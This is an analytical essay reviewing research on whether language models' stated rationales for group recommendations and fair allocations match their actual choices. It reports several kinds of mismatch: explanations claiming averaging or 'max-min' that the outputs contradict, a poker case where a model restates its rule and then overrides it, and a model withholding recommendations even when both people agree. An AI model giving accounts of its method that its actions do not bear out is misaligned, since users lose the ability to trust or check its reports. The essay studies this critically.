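Phi's figures allow a firmer calculation because nearly all its explanations mentioned averaging. At 75 items, 94.4% of them did, and its lists' average score against ADD was 0.81. The lists with averaging claims could have averaged at most 0.86, even if every other list had scored zero. A list that ranked the items by average would score 1. If each list with an averaging claim were either perfect or no better than random, at least about a quarter would have to be no better than random. More likely, a larger number were somewhat wrong.

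Llama's explanations changed without a matching change in its lists. Mentions of averaging rose from 21.4% at 25 items to 73.8% at 75, while the match with ADD fell from 0.92 to 0.77. The raw fall exaggerates the contrast, since the corrected scores go from 0.76 to 0.61 and all of that drop comes before 50 items. But between 50 and 75 items, mentions of averaging rose by 33 percentage points while the corrected match hardly moved, so the increase in mentions doesn't seem to come from more averaging.

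Waterschoot and colleagues describe Llama's explanations as becoming more specific as the number of items grew, which is true but incomplete, because other criteria also appeared. At 75 items, 73.8% of the explanations mentioned averaging and 74.8% mentioned similarity, so at least 48.6% must have mentioned both. An explanation that names two criteria without giving their weights is no easier to check than one about popularity.

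### Popularity, similarity and diversity

At 25 items, 76.2% of Llama's explanations appealed to popularity without defining it. These explanations were not false, since Llama's lists had high totals and the items on them were popular in the ordinary sense. But the group couldn't learn from them that Llama favored high totals, even though saying so would have been mostly accurate. Asking for an explanation that a novice could follow may have encouraged vagueness but didn't require it, since Phi had the same prompt and was vague in this way only 2.2% of the time.

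The paper reports that undefined popularity became rarer as the number of items increased, but only Llama showed this clearly. Mistral's figure fell and then rose most of the way back, Gemma's fell slightly, and Phi's rose from a very low level.

Claims of diversity are harder to explain. Mistral's rose from 11.2% to 63.8%. A diverse list in an ordinary recommender mixes attributes such as genre or price, but the items here had neither. If "diversity" meant including each member's favourites, Mistral's lists should have moved towards MPL as the claims became more common. They instead moved slightly further from MPL relative to ADD.

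Similarity at least has a possible meaning, because a program can compute how alike two members' ratings are. Commercial recommenders do this to predict how much someone will like an item they haven't tried, using the ratings of people with similar tastes. In this experiment there was nothing to predict, since every member had rated every item, and the ratings were random, so any similarity between members was due to chance. The simplest explanation for the mentions of similarity is that phrases like "users with similar tastes" are common in text about recommender systems, and the prompt had cast the model as an expert on them. That would also explain why the models favoured different extra criteria on identical data, similarity for Llama and diversity for Mistral.

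All these figures depend on the keyword program, which the researchers checked against human labels on only 100 explanations from four models and three sizes, or about eight for each combination. The check is therefore weak evidence that, for instance, the program recognised similarity claims equally well at 25 and 75 items. Still, the program's error rate would have to vary greatly with the number of items to produce a rise like Llama's.

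### Did the models blend several criteria?

Waterschoot and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that the models may have combined several procedures, starting from average ratings and then adjusting the list for similarity or diversity. This could partly explain why the match with ADD declined and mentions of the extra criteria increased as the number of items grew. They add that a list that matches no single rule might still suit the group.

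The corrected scores only partly support this reading. It fits fairly well from 25 to 50 items, where Llama's mentions of similarity and Mistral's mentions of diversity both rose sharply and those two models' match with ADD fell the most. It fits badly from 50 to 75 items, where mentions of the favoured extra criterion rose by 32 percentage points for Llama, 28 for Mistral and 16 for Phi, but none of the three moved further from ADD. Gemma was the only model whose match continued to fall, from 0.63 to 0.53, and its mentions of diversity stayed at about a quarter throughout. Four models and three sizes are too few to settle much, but the extra criteria had no clear effect on the lists.

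Poor arithmetic may be a better explanation. With 75 items and random ratings, the tenth and eleventh items in the ADD ranking typically differ by about 3.5 points in a total out of 400, which is less than one point in the average. A model that estimates averages without writing them down will often get such cases wrong. In the same researchers' study of prescribed rules, small models began to do worse beyond about 100 ratings even though the prompt specified which rule to apply, and 100 was the minimum in this experiment. If poor arithmetic is the cause, "I averaged the ratings" could be a fair description of a rough attempt. It would not so easily explain the lean towards high ratings, unless the estimates gave large numbers too much weight.

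Comparing groups by how much their members agreed might have helped to separate these explanations, because a model that balances members' interests should behave differently when they disagree. The researchers identified 242 "uniform" groups, whose members' ratings were unusually close together, and 236 "divergent" ones. The lists usually matched the rules slightly better for uniform groups, most clearly at 25 items. Only 12 of the 48 differences exceeded 0.05, and five of those were Gemma's, including a gap of 0.11 against LMS at 75 items. The models' explanations showed no clear difference between uniform and divergent groups.

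But this was a weak test, because the researchers drew both kinds of group from the same random ratings and used a cut-off of one standard deviation from the average distance between members. For ratings like these, one standard deviation is only about 6% of that distance with 25 items and under 4% with 75, so the "uniform" groups were barely more alike than the rest. It is still unknown whether the models' explanations would change for a group with much more similar tastes, such as a family that all loves horror films.

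### From averages to single answers

The largest gap in the evidence is that the scores and the labels were averaged separately. These averages show that Phi's averaging claims cannot all have come with accurate averages, and make the same very likely for Gemma, but they don't show how often an explanation disagreed with its list. Measuring that would require scoring only the lists whose explanations name averaging and nothing else. The code and keyword lists are public, so rerunning the experiment this way should not be hard.

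*Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) describes the same team's next system, in which ordinary code works out what each of six rules would recommend. A language model trained on survey answers then predicts how fair, satisfying and agreeable people would find each result, and the group gets the recommendation with the best predicted ratings. Because the rule behind each recommendation is always known, the study did not need to compare a model's explanation with its choice.

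The four models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do not all lean towards ADD. Du asked three 2026 models for a joint choice on the two-person conflict profiles, without naming a rule. On random ratings, ADD matched 95.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's choices, 59.2% of Qwen 3.6 Plus's and 43.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Nearly all the other choices matched LMS. On real film ratings, the shares matching ADD were 55.6%, 60.9% and 26.9%, in the same order. If GPT-5.6 Sol had always explained that it chose the highest combined rating, that explanation would have fitted almost every choice on the random ratings but little more than half on the film ratings.

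Du classified the models' choices but did not score how well their explanations matched those choices. In one worked example that shows both, the user let the model decide how to combine the ratings and asked it to briefly explain its method.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, 10, and option D has the highest minimum, 4. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose C and cited the combined ratings, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose D and cited the minimum. Each model's explanation fit its choice. Du picked this single case as an illustration. It has ten ratings, while the smallest prompt in the 2025 experiment had a hundred.

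## Whether models can follow the rules they name

If a model cites the highest total but recommends an option that doesn't have it, it may have added incorrectly or chosen on other grounds. One way to tell is to specify the rule in the prompt. If the model is told to use ADD and still picks the wrong option, it can't apply the rule reliably. If it applies ADD correctly when told to but departs from it otherwise, inability doesn't explain the mismatch.

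### The 2025 study of prescribed rules

In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 invented groups, each with 2 to 8 members and 5 to 50 items. Each prompt described one of four rules in plain words and listed the members' ratings on a ten-point scale. The models were small versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi, compressed to run on a local computer.

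Llama and Gemma each named a correct item for 56% of the groups, Mistral for 73% and Phi-4 for 83%. Across the four models, accuracy was 82% for MPL, 69% for APP, 62% for ADD and 58% for LMS. The scoring was generous because an answer counted as correct if it included any one of several tied winners, which inflates accuracy for MPL in particular. In a group of eight with 50 items, more than half the items would normally have a 10 from at least one member, so picking an item at random would be correct more than half the time under MPL, but far less often under LMS.

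Phi-4 was nearly perfect up to 80 ratings, but all four models became less accurate from 100 ratings on. For the 245 groups with 50 items, Phi-4's accuracy was only 0.57, and the researchers tried several ways to improve it. Asking for an explanation raised it to 0.59, a difference of about five groups, which could easily be chance. Replacing the item numbers with film titles lowered it to 0.53. Putting three worked examples in the prompt raised it to 0.85, though it was still only 0.71 at 400 ratings.

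The layout of the ratings also mattered. At 200 ratings, Phi-4 scored 0.53 when the prompt grouped the numbers by item and 0.24 when it grouped them by member. Changing the layout or adding a few examples doesn't make a model better at arithmetic, so much of the difficulty probably lay in finding the right numbers or working out what the rule required.

The prompts that asked for an explanation are the closest in the study to an ordinary group chat, and Phi-4 still chose wrongly in 41% of those cases. If its explanations described the rule in the prompt, as the researchers had asked, then each wrong choice came with a description of the rule it broke. A group would have read a clear account of least misery next to an item that least misery rejects, and the model would not have been following a hidden rule.

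Errors in applying a rule could also explain much of Phi-4's behaviour when it was free to choose one. When it was told which rule to use, its top-ten lists scored 0.83 on NDCG@10 at 200 ratings. In the experiment that named no rule, its lists for groups of the same size scored 0.84 against ADD. The comparison is rough because the 0.83 is an average over four rules and the two studies used different rating scales. Still, Phi-4 was unlikely to score much above 0.84 against ADD even if it was applying that rule.

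### Two people and five options

Du limited each prompt to ten ratings so that difficulty applying a rule should not affect the results. To check this, Du told GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus to apply ADD and LMS to 250 conflict profiles. All 1,500 answers were correct. With no errors in 500 trials per model, each model's true error rate on problems like these is probably under 0.6%.

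That result covers only small tables. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a test of models on financial spreadsheets, found that the best reasoning models of the time were nearly perfect at looking up single values but fell short on complex aggregation and sorting. A model's claim to have found the highest total among 300 hotels is therefore less trustworthy than the same claim about five restaurants.

Du's main experiment gave each model 2,000 profiles under each of three instructions, for 18,000 responses across all models. One instruction asked for a joint recommendation without specifying who should decide how to combine the ratings. Under that instruction, as reported earlier, ADD matched nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's choices on random ratings but only 43.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Claude Sonnet 5 can find the ADD winner every time, but it chooses something else more than half the time when it isn't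 told to use ADD. If its stated rationale for such a choice were that the option had the highest total, an arithmetic error would be a poor explanation for the mismatch.

Slips would also have spread the choices over more options. Three of the five options in each conflict profile win under neither ADD nor LMS. Claude Sonnet 5 picked one of these three in only 1.9% of its recommendations on random ratings, and no model picked one on film ratings.

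One fixed rule can produce the same mixture of choices as switching between ADD and LMS. For example, a model could multiply the two people's ratings and pick the option with the highest product, which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean.

| Ratings of X | Ratings of Y | ADD | LMS | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 2 | 5 and 4 | X | Y | Y (20 against 18) |
| 10 and 3 | 5 and 4 | X | Y | X (30 against 20) |

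This model would look like a follower of LMS in one case and of ADD in the other without ever changing its procedure.

### The same question twice

Some of the models' choices changed when Du repeated identical prompts. A model following a fixed rule would have given the same answer each time, except perhaps when options tied.

If each model had chosen at random between the ADD and LMS winners, in the proportions it showed in the main experiment, repeating the test would have changed about 9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's choices and about half of the other two models'. The actual rates were 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10.0% for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Assuming the proportions were similar in the repeat test, Qwen 3.6 Plus seems to favour ADD on some profiles and LMS on others fairly consistently, and Claude Sonnet 5 less so. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always follows ADD on random ratings, and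 its few departures look close to random.

Du also presented the same ratings as a choice of restaurant or trip. Compared with the abstract version, the restaurant wording changed 15.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's choices, 20.0% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 17.6% of Qwen 3.6 Plus's. The travel wording changed 14.8%, 24.0% and 14.4%, respectively. For Claude Sonnet 5, the restaurant wording changed no more choices than asking again did, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it changed nearly twice as many.

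Other models vary between identical runs too. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), eight models made forced choices between values at a temperature of 0, and 1.4% to 8.3% of the choices flipped when the prompt was repeated exactly. Telling the same dilemma as a different story changed 31% to 43% of the choices.

But GPT-5.6 Sol can be very steady when a question has an obvious method. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. It varied the fixed amount from 5 to 15, asked 50 times at each amount, and estimated the amount at which each model was indifferent between the two options. This estimate had a standard deviation of 0.03 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because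 they more often calculate the expected value. Their measure isn't comparable with a rate of changed choices, but it suggests that much of the wavering in Du's experiment comes from the question, since there are several standard ways to settle a disagreement about dinner and only one to value a gamble.

A named rule is therefore best read as a description of one answer. Even if Claude Sonnet 5 always reported its method truthfully, the friends could ask twice with the same ratings and be told first that it had maximised the total, then that it had protected the less satisfied person. Both reports would be true, but the friends could not use either to predict what it would do next month. GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to using ADD consistently on random ratings, but not on film ratings.

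Using different rules for different groups can be sensible. For 16 groups, the system in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, by Waterschoot and colleagues, selected ADD six times, turn-taking four times, LMS and MPL twice each, and APP and the "Majority" rule once each. Participants rated its recommendations about as highly as those of any single rule, or higher. The system could choose among rules, but ordinary code then applied the chosen rule exactly. If a model changes rules when the prompt is identical, differences between groups cannot explain the change.

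### Letting the model choose and explain

Another of Du's instructions let the model choose a reasonable way to combine the ratings and asked it to explain its approach briefly. With this instruction, all three models made a recommendation in every case. The table compares the share of choices that matched ADD with and without the instruction. It includes only the conflict profiles where both of a model's replies picked either the ADD or the LMS winner.

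| | No instruction | Model chooses and explains | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, random ratings | 95.5% | 81.7% | −13.8 (−17.2 to −10.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, random ratings | 45.1% | 53.5% | +8.5 (4.6 to 12.4) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, random ratings | 58.9% | 81.3% | +22.3 (18.0 to 26.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, film ratings | 55.6% | 58.1% | +2.5 (−2.5 to 7.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, film ratings | 26.9% | 40.1% | +13.1 (8.2 to 17.8) |
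| Qwen 3.6 Plus, film ratings | 60.9% | 85.9% | +24.9 (20.5 to 29.3) |

Five of the six shifts are real effects of the prompt, because random variation between runs would not push hundreds of choices in one direction. The instruction both let models choose a method and required them to explain it. Either part might have changed the choices, so the cause of the shifts is unclear.

The request for an explanation is a plausible cause of these shifts. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models the same gambles with and without a request for a one-sentence justification. The request changed the models' choices, more so in conversational models than in those trained for mathematical reasoning, and usually moved them closer to the option with the higher expected payoff. If asking for an explanation generally favours whatever is easiest to calculate and defend, it would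 push group choices towards ADD, as happened with Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. GPT-5.6 Sol moved the other way on random ratings, so this can't fully explain the shifts.

Phi-4's small change, from 0.57 to 0.59, doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers had already told Phi-4 which rule to use, so an explanation could affect only how well it applied the rule. To separate the two causes, Du would have needed two more versions of the prompt, one that let the model choose the rule without asking for an explanation and one that asked for an explanation without letting it choose.

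### Stating a rule and then overriding it

The 1,500 correct answers show that the models can apply a rule given in the prompt. A model might still fail to follow a rule it names unprompted, which Du did not measure.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, made that comparison for poker. Before each decision, a model wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify the cost of staying in, the rule for comparing the two, and its decision. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance at 42% and the minimum at 16.7%. The rule it had just restated was to raise if the gap was more than five points, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

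Decisions like this made up a third of the errors by Claude Haiku 4.5 that Wang could classify, but only 8% of those by DeepSeek-Reasoner. These errors don't come from bad arithmetic or from choosing among rules left open to the model. A model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions, but 99.5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors of this kind were on the cautious side. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically, without second-guessing the hand, cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

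The same thing could happen with a group. A model might add the ratings correctly, state that it is choosing by the total, and then reject the highest-scoring option because one person gave it a 1. Errors that nearly always favoured the least satisfied member would suggest that the model was overriding its stated rule, while errors in all directions would suggest bad arithmetic.

Wang also found that some apparent mismatches came from how a program read the model's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to act against its stated decision 26.4% of the time when the program searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", but 0.7% of the time when the program read the decision from a labelled line. The model had mentioned several possible moves while thinking, and the search had often picked the wrong one. A program could make the same mistake with a rationale that discusses both the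 total and the lowest rating before settling on one.

### When the users keep the choice of rule

Models rarely point out that there is a rule to choose. When not told who should decide, Du's three models went straight to a recommendation on 93% to 98% of the conflict profiles. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found a similar pattern with ambiguous factual questions and ten older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the models recognised the majority of ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity, but they nearly always just answered when given the questions directly. Even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time.

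Du's remaining instruction was not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices. On 1,200 conflict profiles per model, GPT-5.6 Sol made one recommendation and the other two models made none. In nearly every reply, the models listed the option each approach would lead to and asked which approach the user wanted. In the case with options C and D described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol identified C as the option with the highest combined rating and D as the one with the highest minimum. Anyone with the ratings can check such a statement, because it doesn't describe how the model reached a decision.

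The models still made recommendations under this instruction. When both people had the same favourite, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended it every time, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.5% of cases and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 82.8%. In the remaining cases, the models recommended nothing even though the two people agreed.

The models differed most when the two people had different favourites but ADD and LMS picked the same option. GPT-5.6 Sol made a recommendation in only 1.0% of these cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 20.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 65.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's reluctance fits the wording of the instruction, though it may look excessive. If two people rate one option 7 and 7 and another 10 and 2, ADD and LMS both pick the first, while MPL picks the second. The instruction did not say whether MPL is a reasonable way for two people to choose, so it left open whether the model should ask a question in such cases.

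## When the stated aim is fairness

A model can give fairness as its reason for almost any choice, and few people will object. But the reason is hard to check because it doesn't name an aggregation rule. The group has to decide what "fair" means before it can work out which option fairness requires.

Most research on this question concerns dividing things among people, as when siblings share out heirlooms, rather than choosing one thing for everybody. Each person gets something different, so one test of fairness is whether anyone envies another's share. Economists have precise definitions of a fair division, but these often conflict.

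### Five criteria

In the definitions below, vᵢ(S) is the value person i places on a set of goods S, the sum of the values they place on each good in it. Aᵢ is the bundle person i receives, M is the set of all goods, and n is the number of people. The goods are indivisible.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair i, j |
| Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) | for every pair i, j where Aⱼ isn't empty, vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g) for some good g in Aⱼ |
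| Proportionality | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M) / n for every i |
| Maximin | the lowest vᵢ(Aᵢ) is as high as possible |
| Total welfare | Σᵢ vᵢ(Aᵢ) is as high as possible |

Maximin is LMS applied to bundles, and total welfare is ADD. Envy-freeness is often impossible. When two people want one bicycle, whoever goes without it will envy the other. An envy-free allocation can also be wasteful, because throwing every good away leaves nobody envious. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) notes that envy-free allocations may not exist and can conflict with efficiency. EF1 is weaker than envy-freeness, and some allocation always satisfies it.

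In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave models a problem in which three people divide four goods. The problem comes from a questionnaire that Herreiner and Puppe ran in 2007.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

The next table shows the four allocations that people proposed most often, with the value each person receives.

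| Persons 1, 2 and 3 get | Values | Total | Envy-free | EF1 | Proportional | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C; A; B and D | 45, 45, 45 | 135 | no | yes | yes | 26.2% |
| B; C; A and D | 47, 48, 43 | 138 | yes | yes | yes | 26.2% |
| B; A; C and D | 47, 45, 52 | 144 | no | yes | yes | 12.7% |
| B; A and C; D | 47, 93, 20 | 160 | no | no | no | 9.0% |

The equal allocation isn't envy-free, because Person 1 values C, their own good, at 45 and would rather have B and D, which they value at 50. The allocation with the highest total isn't even envy-free up to one good (EF1). Person 3 values their own goods at 20 and Person 2's bundle at 55, and removing C from that bundle still leaves A, which Person 3 values at 23.

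An assistant could call any of the four allocations fair. The first gives everybody the same, the second leaves nobody envying anybody else, and the fourth gives the group the most value. The third has the same minimum as the first, 45, which is the highest possible, and a higher total. The questionnaire respondents were also split, so a tester can't use a common understanding of "fair" in place of a definition.

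### Told to be fair, with no reasons allowed

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, asked three models to allocate goods "fairly" without defining the word. They scored each allocation by how close it came to meeting each criterion. The EF1 score is the largest α, up to 1, for which everyone's bundle is worth at least α times what EF1 requires. The 47, 93, 20 allocation scores 20/23, or 0.87. An allocation scores 0 if one person gets nothing while another gets two goods that the first person wants.

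The table gives the average scores as percentages. The last row shows a standard algorithm, maximum Nash welfare, which picks the allocation with the highest product of the values people receive. In the example above, it picks 47, 45, 52.

| | EF1 | Envy-freeness | Proportionality | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 13 | 20 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 15 | 22 | 94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 12 | 94 |
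| Maximum Nash welfare | 100 | 67 | 81 | 86 |

The models scored 6 to 8 points higher than the algorithm on welfare and at least 64 points lower on EF1. An EF1 score of 35 means that, on average, the person with the most cause for envy had a bundle worth about a third of what EF1 required.

The researchers designed the problems to make welfare and fairness conflict. People broadly agreed on which goods were valuable, but some gave higher numbers to everything. In the default setting, with five people and 15 goods, a person's values could add up to anything from 450 to 1,050. Total welfare is then highest when most of the goods go to whoever has the biggest numbers. As the researchers made these sums more unequal, the models' EF1 scores fell quickly while their welfare stayed high, whereas the algorithm's EF1 scores stayed high while its welfare fell.

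The low EF1 scores in the table depend heavily on the kind of problem. The models did much better on EF1 when there were as many goods as people, because they tended to give each person one. Any such allocation satisfies EF1, since removing a person's only good leaves nothing to envy. The models also did better on real problems from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, where each person spreads 1,000 points over the goods. In an earlier draft, *Don't Try This at Home*, the same researchers drew every value independently from 0 to 10, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closer to EF1 than an algorithm that only maximises welfare.

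The experiment tests whether models carry out an aim they were given. It doesn't test whether the reasons they volunteer are true. The prompt told them to return only a list of goods and recipients, without reasoning, so they never claimed that their allocations were fair. All three models also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would allocate the same goods.

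### Taking out the word "fair"

Cookson and colleagues then tried two prompts that defined EF1 mathematically. One presented it as a fairness criterion for allocating goods, and the other presented it as a problem about numbers and sets, without mentioning fairness or goods.

The first of these raised EF1 scores for all three models, but the scores still fell as people's values became more unequal. The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro held steady with the purely mathematical version, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured welfare.

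The researchers argue that the usual wording brings in a model's own notions of fairness, which it then mixes with the criterion in the prompt. This is plausible for the two models that improved. Both versions used the same numbers and required the same property, so an inability to work out EF1 can't by itself explain why results got worse in only one version as values became more unequal. But the mathematical prompt removed both the word "fair" and the situation of people sharing goods, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A description of people with different needs might lead a model to weigh welfare even without the word "fair".

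The models behaved much the same whether the story involved heirlooms for siblings, machines for company teams or unnamed objects for unnamed people, although each story was only a line long.

The answer format may have mattered more. Hosseini and Khanna usually let models answer freely and extracted the allocation with a second prompt. When they asked for a fixed format straight away, the most common allocation changed in three of ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often towards giving each good to whoever valued it most. They suspect that a form listing the goods, with a blank for each recipient, turns the task into finding the best recipient for each good. Cookson and colleagues used this kind of form, which may have caused some of their models' tendency to favour welfare.

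The fixed form also left the models sensitive to details irrelevant to fairness. On one problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro returned the same allocation 99 times out of 100. That allocation was envy-free and had both the highest total and the highest minimum. After the researchers shuffled the order of the goods, the model returned it 7 times.

### When models explain a fair allocation

Hosseini and Khanna come closer to testing the reasons that models volunteer. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each problem 100 times, asked for the fairest allocation, and said there were no correct or incorrect answers. The models always explained their choice.

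On the four-good problem, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often returned the envy-free allocation (29% and 77% of responses), while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B most often returned the one with the highest total (36% and 62%). Across the ten questionnaire problems, people chose an allocation with the smallest possible gap between the best-off and worst-off person 30.7% of the time, and no model did so more than 8.5% of the time. So models differ in what they treat as fair, both from each other and from the people they might be choosing for.

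The researchers report that explanations often contained logical errors or described an objective other than the intended one, but they don't give a rate. In the one example they print in full, GPT-4o announced a "Max-Min Fair Allocation" for the four-good problem. It gave B to Person 1, C to Person 2 and D to Person 3, and correctly noted that these were worth 47, 48 and 20. It then gave the remaining good, A, to Person 1 because it said Person 1 had the lower total. The final values were 52, 48 and 20, although another allocation would have given everyone at least 45.

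GPT-4o compared the numbers incorrectly, since 20 is the lowest of the three. Without that error, A would have gone to Person 3 and the values would have been 47, 48 and 43. That result would have been much better for Person 3, but it still wouldn't have been the maximin allocation. GPT-4o was handing out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, and that procedure doesn't reliably find the highest minimum.

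Naming the criterion in the prompt helped less than one might hope. The next table shows how often each model's allocation met the stated objective on the same problem.

| Objective in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal values for everyone | 13% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Highest minimum | 23% | 38% | 26% | 5% |
| No envy | 40% | 70% | 1% | 15% |
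| Highest total | 39% | 96% | 96% | 77% |

Three of the models were far better at maximising the total than at meeting any other objective. Only the total can be maximised by considering each good separately and giving it to the person who values it most. The other objectives require comparing whole allocations, and there are 81 ways to give four goods to three people. A model may therefore end up near the highest total because it is easy to reach, regardless of the model's standard of fairness.

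A further experiment supports this for two of the models. When Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five allocations and asked which was fairest, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time on each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time on four of them. Both models had rarely produced such an allocation themselves. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B almost never picked it. Gemini 1.5 Pro most often chose the allocation with the highest total welfare, so its preference for welfare looks more genuine.

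### How the question shapes the criterion

The word "fair" does have some effect. On the four-good problem, when Hosseini and Khanna asked for the "most desirable" allocation, or simply for "an allocation", all four models most often returned the one with the highest total. When asked for the "fairest" allocation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often returned a different one.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, studied the effect of the question in more detail. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten items and judged the share it had received, rather than allocating the items itself. In some prompts, the researchers asked the model whether the share was acceptable. In others, they asked whether it would keep the share or swap with another pirate. They compared the answers with those of 150 people who answered the same questions.

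The newest model in the study, GPT-5.6-Terra, was stricter than people except when the allocation was envy-free. It accepted every envy-free allocation, while people accepted 81% of them. It accepted 47% of proportional allocations, against 66% for people. When the allocation satisfied EF1 but another pirate had a bundle the model valued more, it accepted 4%, against 39% for people. The choice of question hardly changed its acceptance rate, which was 30% when it was asked whether the share was acceptable and 26% when it was offered a swap. For people, the rates were 73% and 31%.

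This result doesn't necessarily contradict what Cookson and colleagues found, because GPT-5.6-Terra was judging its own share, while the older models were dividing goods among others. The findings seem opposed because a model that requires envy-freeness should not accept an allocation just for its high welfare. Han and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-5.6-Terra would apply the standard it uses as a recipient to allocations it makes itself.

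To find out which criterion lay behind the verdicts, the researchers looked at the written reasoning of three open models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4, but not GPT-5.6-Terra. A judge model read 4,500 responses and labelled the main criterion in each. The table shows the most common criterion for allocations that weren't envy-free.

| Information in the prompt | Question | Most common criterion | Share of responses |
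|---|---|---|---|
| Own bundle only | Is your share acceptable? | Proportionality | 75–100% |
| All bundles, own values | Is your share acceptable? | Proportionality | 28–47% |
| All bundles, others' values too | Is your share acceptable? | Envy-freeness | 56–95% |
| All bundles | Keep or swap? | Size of own payoff | 65–97% |

Some of this was unavoidable, because a model that can't see the other bundles can't check for envy. But with the same bundles and values in view, changing the question from "acceptable" to "keep or swap" shifted the model's reasoning from a fair share to its own gain. The main exception was envy-free allocations, where the reasoning appealed to envy-freeness whichever question was asked. Han and colleagues argue that the two questions pose different decisions, not the same decision in different words, and that seems right. Still, whoever writes the question partly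 chooses the criterion, perhaps without noticing.

In 37.3% of responses, the judge found none of the seven formal notions in the study. In most of these (30.9% of all responses), the model considered only the size of its own payoff. Self-interest can be hard to distinguish from envy-freeness, because a selfish model might ask whether another pirate's bundle would be worth more to it, which is also the test for envy. A second judge model sometimes labelled such comparisons as pure self-interest where the first had labelled them as envy-freeness. The two judges agreed on the criterion in 77.5% of responses.

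The two judges also recorded whether the criterion matched the allocation, and they agreed with each other 87.6% of the time. That figure is easy to misread as the match rate, which the paper doesn't report. The kappa of 0.71 allows a rough estimate. Together with 87.6% agreement, it implies that the judges would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance. If both found matches equally often, the match rate was near either 30% or 70%, but these two figures don't determine which.

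Even the true rate would not show whether the models followed the criteria they cited, because it only measures whether the reasoning mentions the property that the allocation has. If a model applies proportionality to an EF1 allocation and rejects it because its share is too small, it has followed its criterion but would still count as a mismatch. A more useful check would test whether the verdict follows from the cited criterion. In one prompt, for example, the treasure is worth 236 to the model and its share is worth 73. A proportional share would be a quarter of 236, or 59, so a model that cites proportionality should accept. Han and colleagues had the reasoning and verdicts needed to run this check on all their responses, but they don't report doing so.

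### Is high welfare a kind of fairness?

A defender of the models could reply that maximising welfare is a respectable view of fairness. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of models' healthcare decisions, lists maximising benefit among the principles for allocating scarce medical resources, alongside equal treatment and priority for the worst off. A hospital that gives its last ventilator to the patient most likely to survive isn't obviously unfair to the others. If a prompt's only instruction is to decide "fairly", choosing the option with the highest total welfare doesn't violate it.

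That is a good defence of the default results in Cookson and colleagues' experiment. But once a user or a model has named a criterion, a different one can't justify the result. The defence therefore doesn't cover the prompts that defined EF1, where the user had already chosen the criterion, or GPT-4o's "Max-Min" allocation, which had a low minimum and a total of 120 when 160 was possible.

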